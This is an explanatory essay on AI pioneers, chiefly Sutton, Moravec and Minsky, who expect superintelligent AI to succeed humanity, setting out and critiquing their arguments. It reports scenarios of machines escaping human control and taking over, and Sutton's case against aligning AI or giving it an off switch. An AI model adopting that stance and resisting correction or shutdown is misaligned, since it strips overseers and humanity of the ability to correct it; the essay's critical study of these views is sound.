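# AI pioneers who expect AI to supersede humanity and do not call it a catastrophe

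## Who these researchers are and what they deny

Several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines far more intelligent than any person to take over from humans one day, and do not regard this as a disaster. The best known are Richard Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. They took up this position decades apart and defend it differently. Some see machines as humanity's natural heirs, while Schmidhuber mainly argues that the change will do humans little harm. The change is usually called succession, which means that control over the future passes from humans to AI systems, whether or not any humans survive.

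Many other researchers think AI could supersede humanity, and they dread it. Much of the work on AI safety began as an attempt to prevent it, so it seems odd at first that people who did so much to build the technology look forward to it or are untroubled by it.

### The four founders

Sutton is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta. He and Andrew Barto laid the foundations of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent (a program that acts on its surroundings) learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. When a program learns backgammon this way, for example, nobody has to show it the right moves. It plays, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to wins more likely next time. Barto and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, a computing prize, for this work, which they began publishing in the 1980s (ACM, 2024). Sutton also co-wrote the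 standard textbook on the subject, and Amii, the Alberta research institute he advises, counts more than 93,000 citations of his publications.

Schmidhuber has directed IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, since 1995, and has also led the AI initiative at KAUST, a Saudi university, since 2021. He is best known for long short-term memory, which he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. It is a type of neural network (a program made of many simple connected units whose connections change during training) that can carry information across a long sequence, such as a sentence. In the 2010s it was the dominant technique for many language tasks, in both research and commercial products. He has also argued publicly for years with more celebrated colleagues over who invented what.

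Moravec is a roboticist. For his Stanford doctorate, finished in 1980, he worked on a cart with a television camera that a large computer steered through cluttered obstacle courses. At Carnegie Mellon University he then developed a way for robots to map their surroundings as a grid of free and occupied cells, and in 2003 he co-founded a company that builds robots that navigate without human help. His book *Mind Children* (1988) is the earliest full statement of the outlook the four men share.

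Minsky, who died in 2016, helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. He co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and received the Turing Award in 1969. In *The Society of Mind* he described the mind as many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. On that view, an engineer could in principle build a mind.

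These careers are a good reason to listen to the four on what machines could learn to do, though experts of equal standing disagree with them even on that. Whether humans should welcome being overtaken is an ethical question, and inventing a learning algorithm gives nobody special authority on it, so these careers are a much weaker reason to defer to the four there.

### Three questions in one

People who argue about succession often conflate three separate questions: whether AI will surpass humans, what will then happen to humans, and whether that would be bad. A person can be certain that machines will overtake us and have no idea what will happen to humans afterwards. Two people can also agree on every event of the next century and disagree about whether the outcome is bad.

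All four expect superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Moravec based his forecast on the price of hardware. In 1998 he estimated that a computer as fast as a human brain would cost about $1,000 by the mid-2020s. Sutton said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers would eventually figure out how intelligence works and would not stop at the human level.

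This outlook differs from that of people who are calm because they think the whole prospect overblown. Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that large language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence however large they grow. He does expect machines with other designs to overtake people eventually, but he expects people to keep those machines under control, whereas Sutton is calm even about machines that people do not control.

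The two men's views on language models are closer than one might expect. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience instead of from human beings. Arguing that chatbots are overrated therefore does not challenge Sutton's view that AI will succeed humanity.

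Geoffrey Hinton thinks people should try hard to prevent AI from superseding humanity. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, and in 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Soon afterwards he said publicly that humanity might turn out to be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Sutton could have said the same, but Hinton meant it as a warning, whereas Sutton told Patel that humans should be proud of bringing about such a transition. Hinton is also less sure than Sutton that succession will come. Better forecasts might narrow that difference, but they would not settle whether succession would be a loss.

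Most of the technical work on safety addresses the remaining question, what will happen to humans. Alignment means making an AI system's goals fit what its makers or humanity want. Safety researchers worry that a superintelligence with other goals might harm people without malice, simply because people or the resources they live on were in its way. Schmidhuber disputes this prediction because he thinks superintelligent AI will lose interest in humans and so leave them alone. Sutton, Moravec and Minsky rely more on the value judgement that the machines would be worthy heirs or that humans have no special claim to stay in charge. Schmidhuber's prediction would be wrong if machines treated humans badly, but a person who thinks it right that humans should give way could watch the same events and see no reason to change his mind.

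### What might become of humans

"Succession" covers very different fates for humans. In the mildest version, they merge with machines, first through brain implants and perhaps later by moving their minds into computers. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 where a biologist said he hoped for such a merger and wanted AI to work out how to achieve it. He added that only a select group of people would make it through, which leaves open what happens to everyone else.

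Humans might also live on in safety and comfort, perhaps richer than anyone today, but with no say in where the world goes. The permanent loss of humans' ability to steer their collective future is called disempowerment. Sutton plays down how much there is to lose, and told Patel that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or nation states. He is right about individuals, but disempowerment concerns humanity as a whole. Some humans can now change the world's course, and later generations can undo what they did, but no human could do either after permanent disempowerment.

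A third possibility is that humans die out by choice, for instance because they stop having children and come to think of AI systems as their descendants. This may not be gentle, because the people who die may not be the ones who choose. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) describes a slow extinction of this kind, in which companies automate one industry after another until mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need can run without people. In his account, the industries that serve only humans, such as farming and health care, wither, and pollution, exhausted resources or war then kill off the population. Critch expects 1 to 10 percent of humans to tolerate the process willingly and gain power from it until they die too, while the rest have no choice.

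Finally, AI systems might kill everyone, quickly and against everyone's will. Few people defend this outcome itself, but some accept a future without humans and ask little about how it would come about. At the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because the machines had learned from human writing and so something of the human spirit would live on in them.

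The pioneers often do not specify which of these fates they have in mind. Sutton, for example, said in his interview with Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" was inevitable, but those two futures would be very different for an ordinary person. He allowed that outcomes could be good or bad and wanted change to be voluntary, but he did not say what would become of people who declined. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that Sutton told the *Wall Street Journal* that most species go extinct, that humans are not sacred, and that their replacement would be acceptable if they really were holding the universe back. These remarks are second-hand and the last is conditional, but they show that his approval does not depend on humans surviving.

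This vagueness causes trouble when people estimate how likely a disaster is. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. People informally call their probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe their "p(doom)". Critch put his at about 85 percent in 2024, which he presented as his own judgement. He added the probabilities of two routes to extinction: 35 percent for losing control of one of the first AI systems with human-like general ability, and a further 50 percent for the slow industrial process. Both routes end with every human dead, so it is clear what his estimate covers. An estimate that also included permanent disempowerment would measure something different, and someone who thinks that worthy machines could fulfil humanity's potential might not count every succession as a catastrophe.

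### Where the word "successionism" comes from

Critch's essay also appears to have introduced the word "successionism", which he chose "for lack of a better term". He used it narrowly, for the view of people who expect AI to drive humans extinct within the lifetimes of people now living and who accept that. Several of the reasons he lists for accepting it don't involve admiring machines. An egoist may use AI for his own ends and not care what follows, and a misanthrope may think humanity deserves extinction. Others regard AI systems as humanity's children and consider it normal for the parents to die, which comes closest to what Moravec and Minsky wrote. Critch guessed that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, and people who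 confide such views to someone known for worrying about extinction may not be typical.

The meaning has since widened. Vox uses "AI successionists" for people who consider AI humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it, even if that meant human extinction. Critch's definition required people to expect extinction, while this one only requires them to accept it if necessary. Sutton fits the broader definition fairly well, but it is much less clear that he fits Critch's, since he has not predicted that humans will die out within our lifetimes.

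"Successionism" now generally means the view that succession would be good or acceptable, and mostly critics use the word. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, for example, sets aside whether the view is true and looks for reasons it might spread regardless. People to whom the word is applied are warier of it. Not everyone accepted the label even at the New York symposium, which Daniel Faggella organised on AI that would deserve to replace humanity. In *AI After Us*, a recorded conversation with Faggella, Wright (2026) spent part of the discussion on whether Faggella himself is a "successionist". Minsky died eight years before Critch proposed the term, so he never accepted or rejected it.

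## Moravec and Minsky on robots as humanity's children

Hans Moravec set out his case in *Mind Children* and developed it in *Robot* (1999). Marvin Minsky borrowed the phrase "mind-children" for a 1994 article in *Scientific American*. Both men told their readers not to fear being overtaken, because the machines would be our children. Much of their case rests on this comparison, which Sutton has since used too.

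### From genes to machines

In *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) begins his argument by describing the human body as the product of a DNA tape holding about a billion bits of information, which natural selection accumulated over at least three billion years. Selection is slow because each experiment needs a new body. Learning is faster, since an animal can change the connections between its nerve cells and try again the same day. Language then allowed discoveries to outlive the people who made them, and machines for storing information sped up the process again. He wrote that technical culture now rediscovers in years what took biological evolution millions of years.

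Culture still depends on people to read the books and repair the machines. Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. He called this a new "genetic takeover", a phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with clay crystals and that organic molecules later took over from them. Moravec expected human DNA to be displaced in the same way, and wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

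To estimate when the takeover would come, Moravec compared computers with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million fibres leave the retina, each carrying some ten results a second, and a vision program of the 1980s needed at least 100 instructions to compute one result. The retina therefore does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got ten trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

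Moravec's compromise figure is a guess, but at the rate of progress he assumed, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by less than seven years. Software is the larger uncertainty, since a computer fast enough to do a brain's work can still lack a program that does it. Moravec expected roboticists to develop such programs by retracing animal evolution, adding one ability at a time.

### Retirement and what follows it

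Moravec explained the economic part of the story most clearly in a 1995 interview for *Wired*, which Platt reports in *Superhumanism*. He expected general-purpose robots around 2010, robots that learn from their own results by 2020, and robots that plan by simulating the world by 2030. By about 2040, robots would do every job at least as well as people. Nobody would have to impose this, because customers would buy each generation of robots for its usefulness. Companies would automate from the assembly line upwards until machines did the managing too. Governments would tax these companies and pay everyone a pension from birth.

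Platt asked what would stop robot-run companies from stealing and cheating on their taxes. Moravec proposed policing and antitrust rules, conceded that the system was unstable, and said that making the machines and the laws that control them would be the most important thing humanity ever does. In his forecast, though, control does not last. Companies move some of their operations into space, where energy and materials are cheap. One goes out of business, and its machines carry on without an owner, competing and redesigning themselves until they far surpass anything on Earth. Eventually they take the planet for their own purposes. Moravec doubted that humanity would last long after that, but thought the takeover would be "swift and painless".

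Moravec puts this more gently in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*. He distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to support them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraints, and says the future belongs to the wild ones. He advises humans to give the machines every advantage and "to bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Moravec did offer some consolation to the retired humans, who would otherwise die out. He told Platt that the machines would take an interest in their origins and would be powerful enough to trace atomic events backwards and re-create everyone who had ever lived. The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, called this idea "a total misconception", because nobody could know the physical state of the world accurately enough to run it backwards.

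### Moving a mind out of its brain

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec presents mind transfer as his solution to the "annoying certainty" that machines will overtake us in every area. This solution requires that the person in the machine be the same person who was in the brain, which he defends with a theory he calls pattern identity. According to this theory, a person is the pattern and process going on in a human body, and survives as long as the process continues, whatever it runs on. The rival theory, body identity, holds that a person is the particular matter of that body. Against this, Moravec points out that our bodies replace their matter over the years without anyone concluding that we have died.

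The thought experiment Moravec built on this goes back to his schooldays, when he suggested to a fellow student that someone might replace human neurons one at a time with man-made parts. In the *After Life* version, you lie fully conscious in an operating room while a robot surgeon rests a hand on your exposed brain. Instruments in the hand map the top few millimetres and record the signals passing through them. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and adjusts it until its output almost perfectly matches the tissue's. While you press a button, electrodes feed the program's output to the rest of your brain in place of the tissue's own signals. If you notice no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue it replaces and moves down to the next layer. Eventually your skull is empty, your old body dies, and you open your eyes in a new one.

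Because the procedure is gradual, there is no obvious moment at which the patient stops existing. Anyone who thinks the patient dies has to say at which layer it happens, or accept that a person can stop existing gradually. Moravec also described minds that run a thousand times faster, travel by laser beam, copy themselves and merge memories with other people.

Moravec calls the machines our descendants, and he needs pattern identity to do so. On this view a person is essentially a pattern, so humans can continue in machines, and a robot that receives our knowledge and habits of thought receives the sort of thing we are made of. If people were essentially bodies, machines that outlast humanity would only be equipment their owners left behind. But pattern identity implies that a person survives if that person's own pattern continues. A robot that a company designs from scratch has nobody's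 pattern, so the theory gives no reason to regard it as the continuation of any person. At most, the theory makes the comparison with children easier to accept.

It is also unclear whether the operation could ever work. In *Pattern Identity*, a critique of Moravec's argument, John Filiss asks what evidence there is that anyone could upload a mind at all. The theory itself can't be evidence, since it only specifies what would count as success. The *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a 1986 report on the manuscript from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, also questions the engineering. It says that many of the ideas for building tiny computers "involve wishful thinking" and that Moravec does not sufficiently acknowledge this.

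### Minsky's replacement parts

Minsky approaches the subject through ageing in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He writes that average life expectancy had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum lifespan had stayed near 115. Natural selection favours early reproduction and does little to preserve adults whose young no longer need them. The body also has no master list of which cells belong where, so it cannot repair large-scale damage the way a computer restores a program from a backup copy.

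Minsky thought that minds have limits too, and asked whether Einstein was really a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes. To estimate how much a person can learn, he cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed many experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took memory tests. The subjects never retained more than about two bits a second for any extended period. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day over 100 years comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky admitted that the experiments did not much resemble real life, so the figure is rough, but his argument requires only that some limit exist.

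Minsky's remedy was to replace people piece by piece. Surgeons already replaced some organs, and he expected them to attach accessories to the brain, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins its two halves, and eventually to replace every part. A person could not just swap brains with somebody else, he argued, because that would destroy the knowledge and processes that make up his identity. This view of identity is very close to Moravec's pattern identity. Minsky thought a good copy would need to reproduce only as much of each part's function as affects the other parts. He relied on nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom, to make the parts. A million construction machines, each building a thousand parts a second, could produce a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. The resulting mind might think a million times faster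 than ours, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

Minsky did not think it made much sense to talk of "us" and "them" when asking whether machines would replace us, and he preferred Moravec's term for the machines, "mind-children". This is a reasonable answer for people who replace their own parts, since no outside group takes anything from them. But the same article also discusses new brains that never belonged to anyone. Minsky asks how many of these to build, what they should know and who should decide, and says that no popular ethical system is ready for such questions. Such a brain is a new individual, so his reason for dropping the distinction does not apply to it. His closing answer, that robots will inherit the Earth "but they will be our children", applies to both cases without distinguishing them.

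### Penrose's objection

According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Penrose did more damage to the argument in his review for The New York Review of Books, because he challenged the brain operation itself. He wrote that losing a small piece of the cortex can be very hard to notice, and that the patient would have less and less of a mind left to notice with. The patient might therefore gradually lose awareness while still reporting that all was well. The button does not guard against this, because if the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will say "no difference" whether or not the program is conscious.

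Penrose set out three positions. The first is that thinking is computation, and any system that performs the right computation is conscious. The second, which he associated with the philosopher John Searle, is that a computer could reproduce everything the brain does without being aware of anything. Penrose himself held the third, that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can simulate, so computers will never achieve genuine understanding and humans will stay in charge. Capable machines count as evidence against his position. The second is more troubling for Moravec, because his whole forecast could come true and leave "insentient robots" ruling the planet. No test of their behaviour could show that they lacked awareness.

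Searle imagined a man who follows written rules to hold a conversation in Chinese without understanding it. In his *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999), Moravec objected that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of intelligent conversation. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the story, but it does not show that a fast machine would understand anything. When Platt raised the matter, Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it seemed conscious and said that it was. It is strange to put the burden of proof on the doubters when the proposal is to remove people's brains.

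Minsky more bluntly accused the philosophers of assuming what they set out to prove, a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought that thinking needs many different processes, so that others can help when one gets stuck, and that a machine with enough of them would seem conscious to us. It probably would, but Penrose worried that this impression might be wrong.

### What a child has to inherit

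Even if the machines are conscious, they still need some claim to be our heirs. Having been made by people is too weak a claim, since people also made the hydrogen bomb. Shared genes are not required, because adopted children are as much their parents' heirs as any others. Adopted children do receive an upbringing, and Moravec said something similar about robots. In a passage from *Robot* quoted by The Futurist (1999), he wrote that they will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values".

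This is a much better test, but a machine won't necessarily pass it just because humans made it. Moravec's own forecasts suggest that the machines that matter most would fail. In *The Universal Robot* he expects robots to make more and more decisions alone and slowly to develop "a volition and purposes of their own". The tame machines keep human purposes because people work hard to maintain them. The wild ones, which inherit everything, are not supervised this way, and competition among them favors whatever helps a machine expand.

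Moravec expects uploaded humans to fare little better. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines them trying to earn a living among artificial minds in a universe that has become one vast computer network. A human mind with a simulated body would be like someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, it would drop the body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and finally buy replacements for its innermost mental processes from the AIs. Moravec concedes that the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". By his own theory, the person has not survived, because the pattern is gone and only a series of small changes connects the result to the original human.

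He could reply that descendants always drift, and that nobody thinks the fish we descend from were wronged because we have little in common with them. But the comparison with children was reassuring because a human child shares its parents' kind of body and emotions and usually loves them, even if it rebels, and this reply gives that up. *Pigs in Cyberspace* likens the gap between the superminds' affairs and human concerns to the gap between our affairs and those of bacteria. Machines that different from us might count as descendants, but hardly as children, and even a true child has no obvious right to push its parents aside.

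### De Garis and the people who refuse

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent much of the 1990s trying to evolve artificial brains in a Japanese laboratory, thought godlike machines would be magnificent but expected a war over whether to build them. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. "Cosmists" want to build them and see doing so almost as a religious calling. "Terrans" refuse to accept any risk that artilects might exterminate humanity, and in his scenario they attack before the Cosmists can finish. De Garis expected this war late in the twenty-first century and thought it would kill billions. He considered himself a Cosmist but felt torn about it.

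De Garis got his death toll by extrapolating from the rising casualties of past major wars. This is a poor method, because there have been few such wars and none since 1945 has continued the trend. But he did take seriously a group that Moravec and Minsky passed over quickly, and expected the danger to come from people who thought they had everything to lose. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not welcome all this progress, Moravec said they would "get used to it". Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences before writing his article, and was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. He found it worrisome that so many were resigned to dying, and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous.

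## Sutton's case for welcoming succession

Richard Sutton also calls AI systems our offspring, but he bases his forecast on politics rather than on the price of computers, as Moravec did. He argues that nobody is in charge of the world, so nobody can stop what is coming. He separates this forecast from his reasons for welcoming it, which makes his case easier to assess than Moravec's or Minsky's. A listener can accept the forecast without welcoming it, as Patel, who interviewed him in September 2025, roughly did.

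### The four-part argument

When Patel asked for his view of succession, Sutton gave an argument with four premises:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world and gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will inevitably gain resources and power.

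If researchers do all this, superintelligence will exist, and if power goes to the most intelligent, superintelligence will end up with it. A world government could prevent this by forbidding the research or keeping the machines weak, but without one, any group that stops leaves the work to others. Sutton did not spell out this last step, but without it the lack of consensus would be irrelevant to his conclusion.

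Sutton concluded that either AI or augmented humans will take over. He includes augmented humans because his premise about power applies to intelligence in any form, including that of a person with enough machinery attached to the brain. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in 2023, called it inevitable that people would augment themselves with technology. He therefore predicts that people as they are now will lose power, though augmented humans may hold it. He gives no date for this in the argument, and he granted that the results could be good, less good or bad. Patel accepted all four premises, but replied that succession could still mean a wide variety of futures.

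Sutton had presented the same four points in Shanghai on 11 September, about two weeks before the interview appeared. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists them as his tenets of "realistic AI prognostication" and paraphrases the last as "the natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents". "Natural" can mean inevitable or fitting, and Sutton seems to believe this flow of power is both. The journalist David A. Price first noticed him because of a post on X, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* paraphrases: if AI becomes smarter than people, and so could be more powerful, why shouldn't it be? The four premises don't help answer that question, because they could be just as true if the most intelligent agents were cruel.

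### Why he thinks people should be proud

Sutton therefore needs separate reasons for welcoming succession, and he gave Patel several. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, so discovering what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. He made a similar point in 2019, when, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, he said that AI was "not a bizarre artificial alien thing" but people trying to figure out how the mind works. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he regrets the word "artificial" and describes the work as "the natural continuation of what humans are".

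This is a good reason to be proud of AI research, but people who dread succession can be proud for the same reason. A physicist can be proud that her colleagues understood nuclear fission and still wish nobody had built the bomb.

His larger reason is based on what he called the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four great stages, in which dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, life arises on planets, and living things give rise to designed entities. He thinks the last stage is now beginning and that humans should be proud to have brought it about.

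The last two stages differ in how new things come into being. Sutton calls plants, animals and people "replicators" because they make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. Engineers understand the things they design, so they can change them quickly and however they like. Until now, nothing that people designed could itself design anything. Sutton expects AI systems to design other AI systems, until design and construction have replaced replication entirely. He considers this so important that he put "The Age of Design" in the title of his first big public talk after the Turing Award, given in Edmonton in May 2025 (Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) is the recording).

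Moravec's history of the universe also runs from molecules to machines, but he sees the great change as the speeding up of inheritance, whereas Sutton sees it as makers coming to understand what they make. Sutton's view is harder to reconcile with the kind of AI he wants to build. Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a Chinese article on a July 2026 talk, that Sutton urged researchers to let the agent make discoveries itself instead of building in what people have discovered. The agent would even choose which smaller problems to work on. Its designers would understand its learning procedure, but they might understand what it had learned no better than parents understand a grown child's mind.

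Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that the two largest AI systems in the world could never model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. Humans would be in a worse position if they tried to model a mind far more complex than their own. The minds Sutton expects people to design may therefore have more in common with children than his contrast between design and replication allows, since their makers could not fully model them either.

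The four stages also give little support to the idea of replacement. Stars did not vanish when planets formed, and planets did not vanish when life appeared on them. This pattern suggests that designed minds would live alongside humans, so Sutton needs his premise about power to argue for replacement. A later stage also need not be better than an earlier one. Anything good about a universe full of designed minds would have to come from what those minds are like, which we cannot infer from their place in the sequence.

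Sutton's argument about kinship is more original. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AI systems as part of humanity. In his view, we can call them our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. He admitted he found this odd, since people hold their views on the matter so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice.

Moravec needed a theory of personal identity to argue that machines would be our descendants. Sutton does not, because he treats kinship as something people decide on. Critics therefore cannot refute him by showing that machines lack some property. But deciding that a machine is our child gives us no reason to expect it to treat us well, because the decision does not change how it will behave.

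Finally, Sutton is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". He said that humanity may be the best thing so far, but that its record is not very good. He suggested that people who are suspicious of change tend to think the current situation is good.

### Cooperation instead of control

Sutton's political views explain much of his impatience with AI safety. He states the central idea in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles: the politics of AI is like the politics of people, and in both we should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation.

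BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that in Edmonton he gave tariffs, economic sanctions and calls to control speech as examples of centralised control over people. His examples for AI were letters asking for a pause, attempts to align AI systems with people's goals, and limits on the systems' computing power. He found the arguments for the two kinds of control "eerily similar".

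Decentralised cooperation means that people or machines pursue different goals in ways that benefit each other, without anyone directing the whole. A baker and a customer, for example, can trade to their mutual benefit without sharing a goal. In June 2025 Sutton told an audience in Singapore that cooperation is the source of everything good in the world, and that central authorities may become authoritarian or slow everything down. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him as saying "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control".

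Sutton wants to extend this arrangement to machines. He argued in Toronto that people with different goals manage to live together, so AI systems need not share all of ours. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and asked who would have the authority to define them. Rifat reports that Sutton would treat some powerful AI systems more as citizens than as tools, and considers it unethical to enslave them. He did not think systems such as self-driving cars should have this freedom. He also warned that AI systems held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors.

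In Singapore, Sutton concluded that people should change the world AI systems live in instead of changing the systems. He said that agents that grow up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, and he wants a world where cooperation comes naturally to AI.

Sutton is partly right. An authority strong enough to halt AI research everywhere would itself be dangerous, and so would a government or company with sole control of a superintelligence. But the measures on his list have little in common. A worldwide limit on computing power needs a central authority, but alignment also includes a company's efforts to make its own product honest, which don't need one.

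A harder problem is that cooperation depends on mutual benefit, and Sutton himself expects the most intelligent agents to accumulate power. Once machines can do everything that humans do, and more cheaply, it is not obvious what humans would have to offer them. As long as the stronger partner cannot simply take what the weaker one owns, it can gain from trading even with a partner who is worse at everything, because trade lets it concentrate on what it does best. People trade partly because laws, police and the threat of retaliation deter theft, and Sutton does not say what would deter a superintelligence from taking what humans own.

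At the Toronto session Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said that the historical record contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and added that he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. But humans exterminated the dodo and the great auk, and neither extinction required malice. The Neanderthals, whom Sutton mentioned to Patel as a group that might have given rise to *Homo sapiens*, are not an encouraging example either. They were mostly our cousins, not our ancestors, and they died out after modern humans reached their territory, though researchers still disagree about how far our ancestors were to blame.

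His politics also fits awkwardly with his forecast. In the four-part argument, he treats the absence of a central authority as a fact about the world, but in Singapore he defended it, telling his audience that "we just have to resist the calls for centralised control". If humanity were really incapable of coordinating, there would be nothing to resist, and if it can coordinate, succession becomes less inevitable the more people reject his advice.

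Sutton told Patel that it was very important for change to be voluntary. But people who can refuse a brain implant cannot refuse to live in a world where someone else has built a superintelligence. Sutton also told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants, because others will want something different and conflict will follow. The same objection applies to a small number of researchers who create humanity's successors when most people would prefer that they didn't.

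Sutton is harsher about people who warn of disaster. In March 2025, just after the Turing Award announcement, he said that "the doomers are out of line" and that their concerns were overblown. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports that he dislikes the term "AI safety" and that his greatest fear is that people will make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems. He was disappointed in fellow researchers who he thought were helping to demonise their own field. But he said he would not work on military AI, and that nobody should be eager to build AI that projects force.

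Andrew Barto, who founded reinforcement learning with Sutton and shared the Turing Award with him, has warned about AI. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no pause, no limit on computing and no new authority, so it was hardly a call for centralised control. Sutton later charged in Shanghai that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it, but that description does not fit Barto, a retired professor, very well. Barto's signature does not show that he is right about the risk, but it does show that the two founders of reinforcement learning can disagree about whether extinction is worth worrying about.

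### Patel's objections

Patel did not dispute that succession was coming, but he asked why anyone should be comfortable with it. Even if we leave AI aside, he said, and consider only future generations of humans, who will probably be more numerous and more capable than we are, some possible futures would alarm us. The Nazis were humans, and if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing power to them. Calling AI systems part of humanity is therefore little reason to be comfortable with succession, especially when they may gain great power quickly and we do not fully understand them.

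Sutton replied that most people have little influence on world affairs anyway, and that how people feel about change depends on how good they think the present is. Neither reply answers the objection, because people with no say in who governs still have good reason to care whether Nazis do.

Patel then gave the example of a Russian in the early 1900s who agreed that the tsar was governing badly and that the country needed change. That person should still have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it, Patel argued, because the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. This is the right response to Sutton's complaint about humanity's record. A bad record is a reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that AI would be better, which is the point in dispute.

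This time Sutton agreed that we should be concerned about the future and try to make it good. But he warned against feeling entitled to have things always go our way because we were here first, and he asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have. He said people have far more control over their own lives and families, and would do well to work on goals there.

The question about one species is serious, and Patel had not answered it. The advice about families is weaker, because parents who want their children to live long and safe lives can't treat the arrival of superintelligence as other people's concern.

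In his last analogy, Patel compared shaping AI to raising children. He said it would be wrong for parents to plan that their son will be president and their daughter will run Intel, but sensible to give them good values so that they behave decently if they do come to power. Sutton asked whether there were universal values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but pointed out that parents educate their children without waiting for agreement, and suggested honesty and a refusal to do harm as targets for AI. Sutton accepted the idea of teaching general principles, added his condition that change be voluntary, and said "that's all good".

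By the end, the two men agreed more than Sutton's reputation would suggest. Sutton had said much the same in an interview with IBM earlier that year. In the Japanese version, *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he says that parents who show compassion and fairness raise children who adopt those values, and that AI systems can learn them in the same way. He adds that people who treat AI systems as enemies risk building systems that have every reason to resist them.

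They still differ over what to do if the upbringing fails. Patel wanted values that were "steerable" as well as good, which would let people correct a mistake. Sutton rejects even an off switch, the most basic means of correction. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and complained that people discussing AI simply assume we should want control. Most parents would be appalled by such a button, but courts and police can restrain a violent adult, and parents do not raise children who could overpower everyone else.

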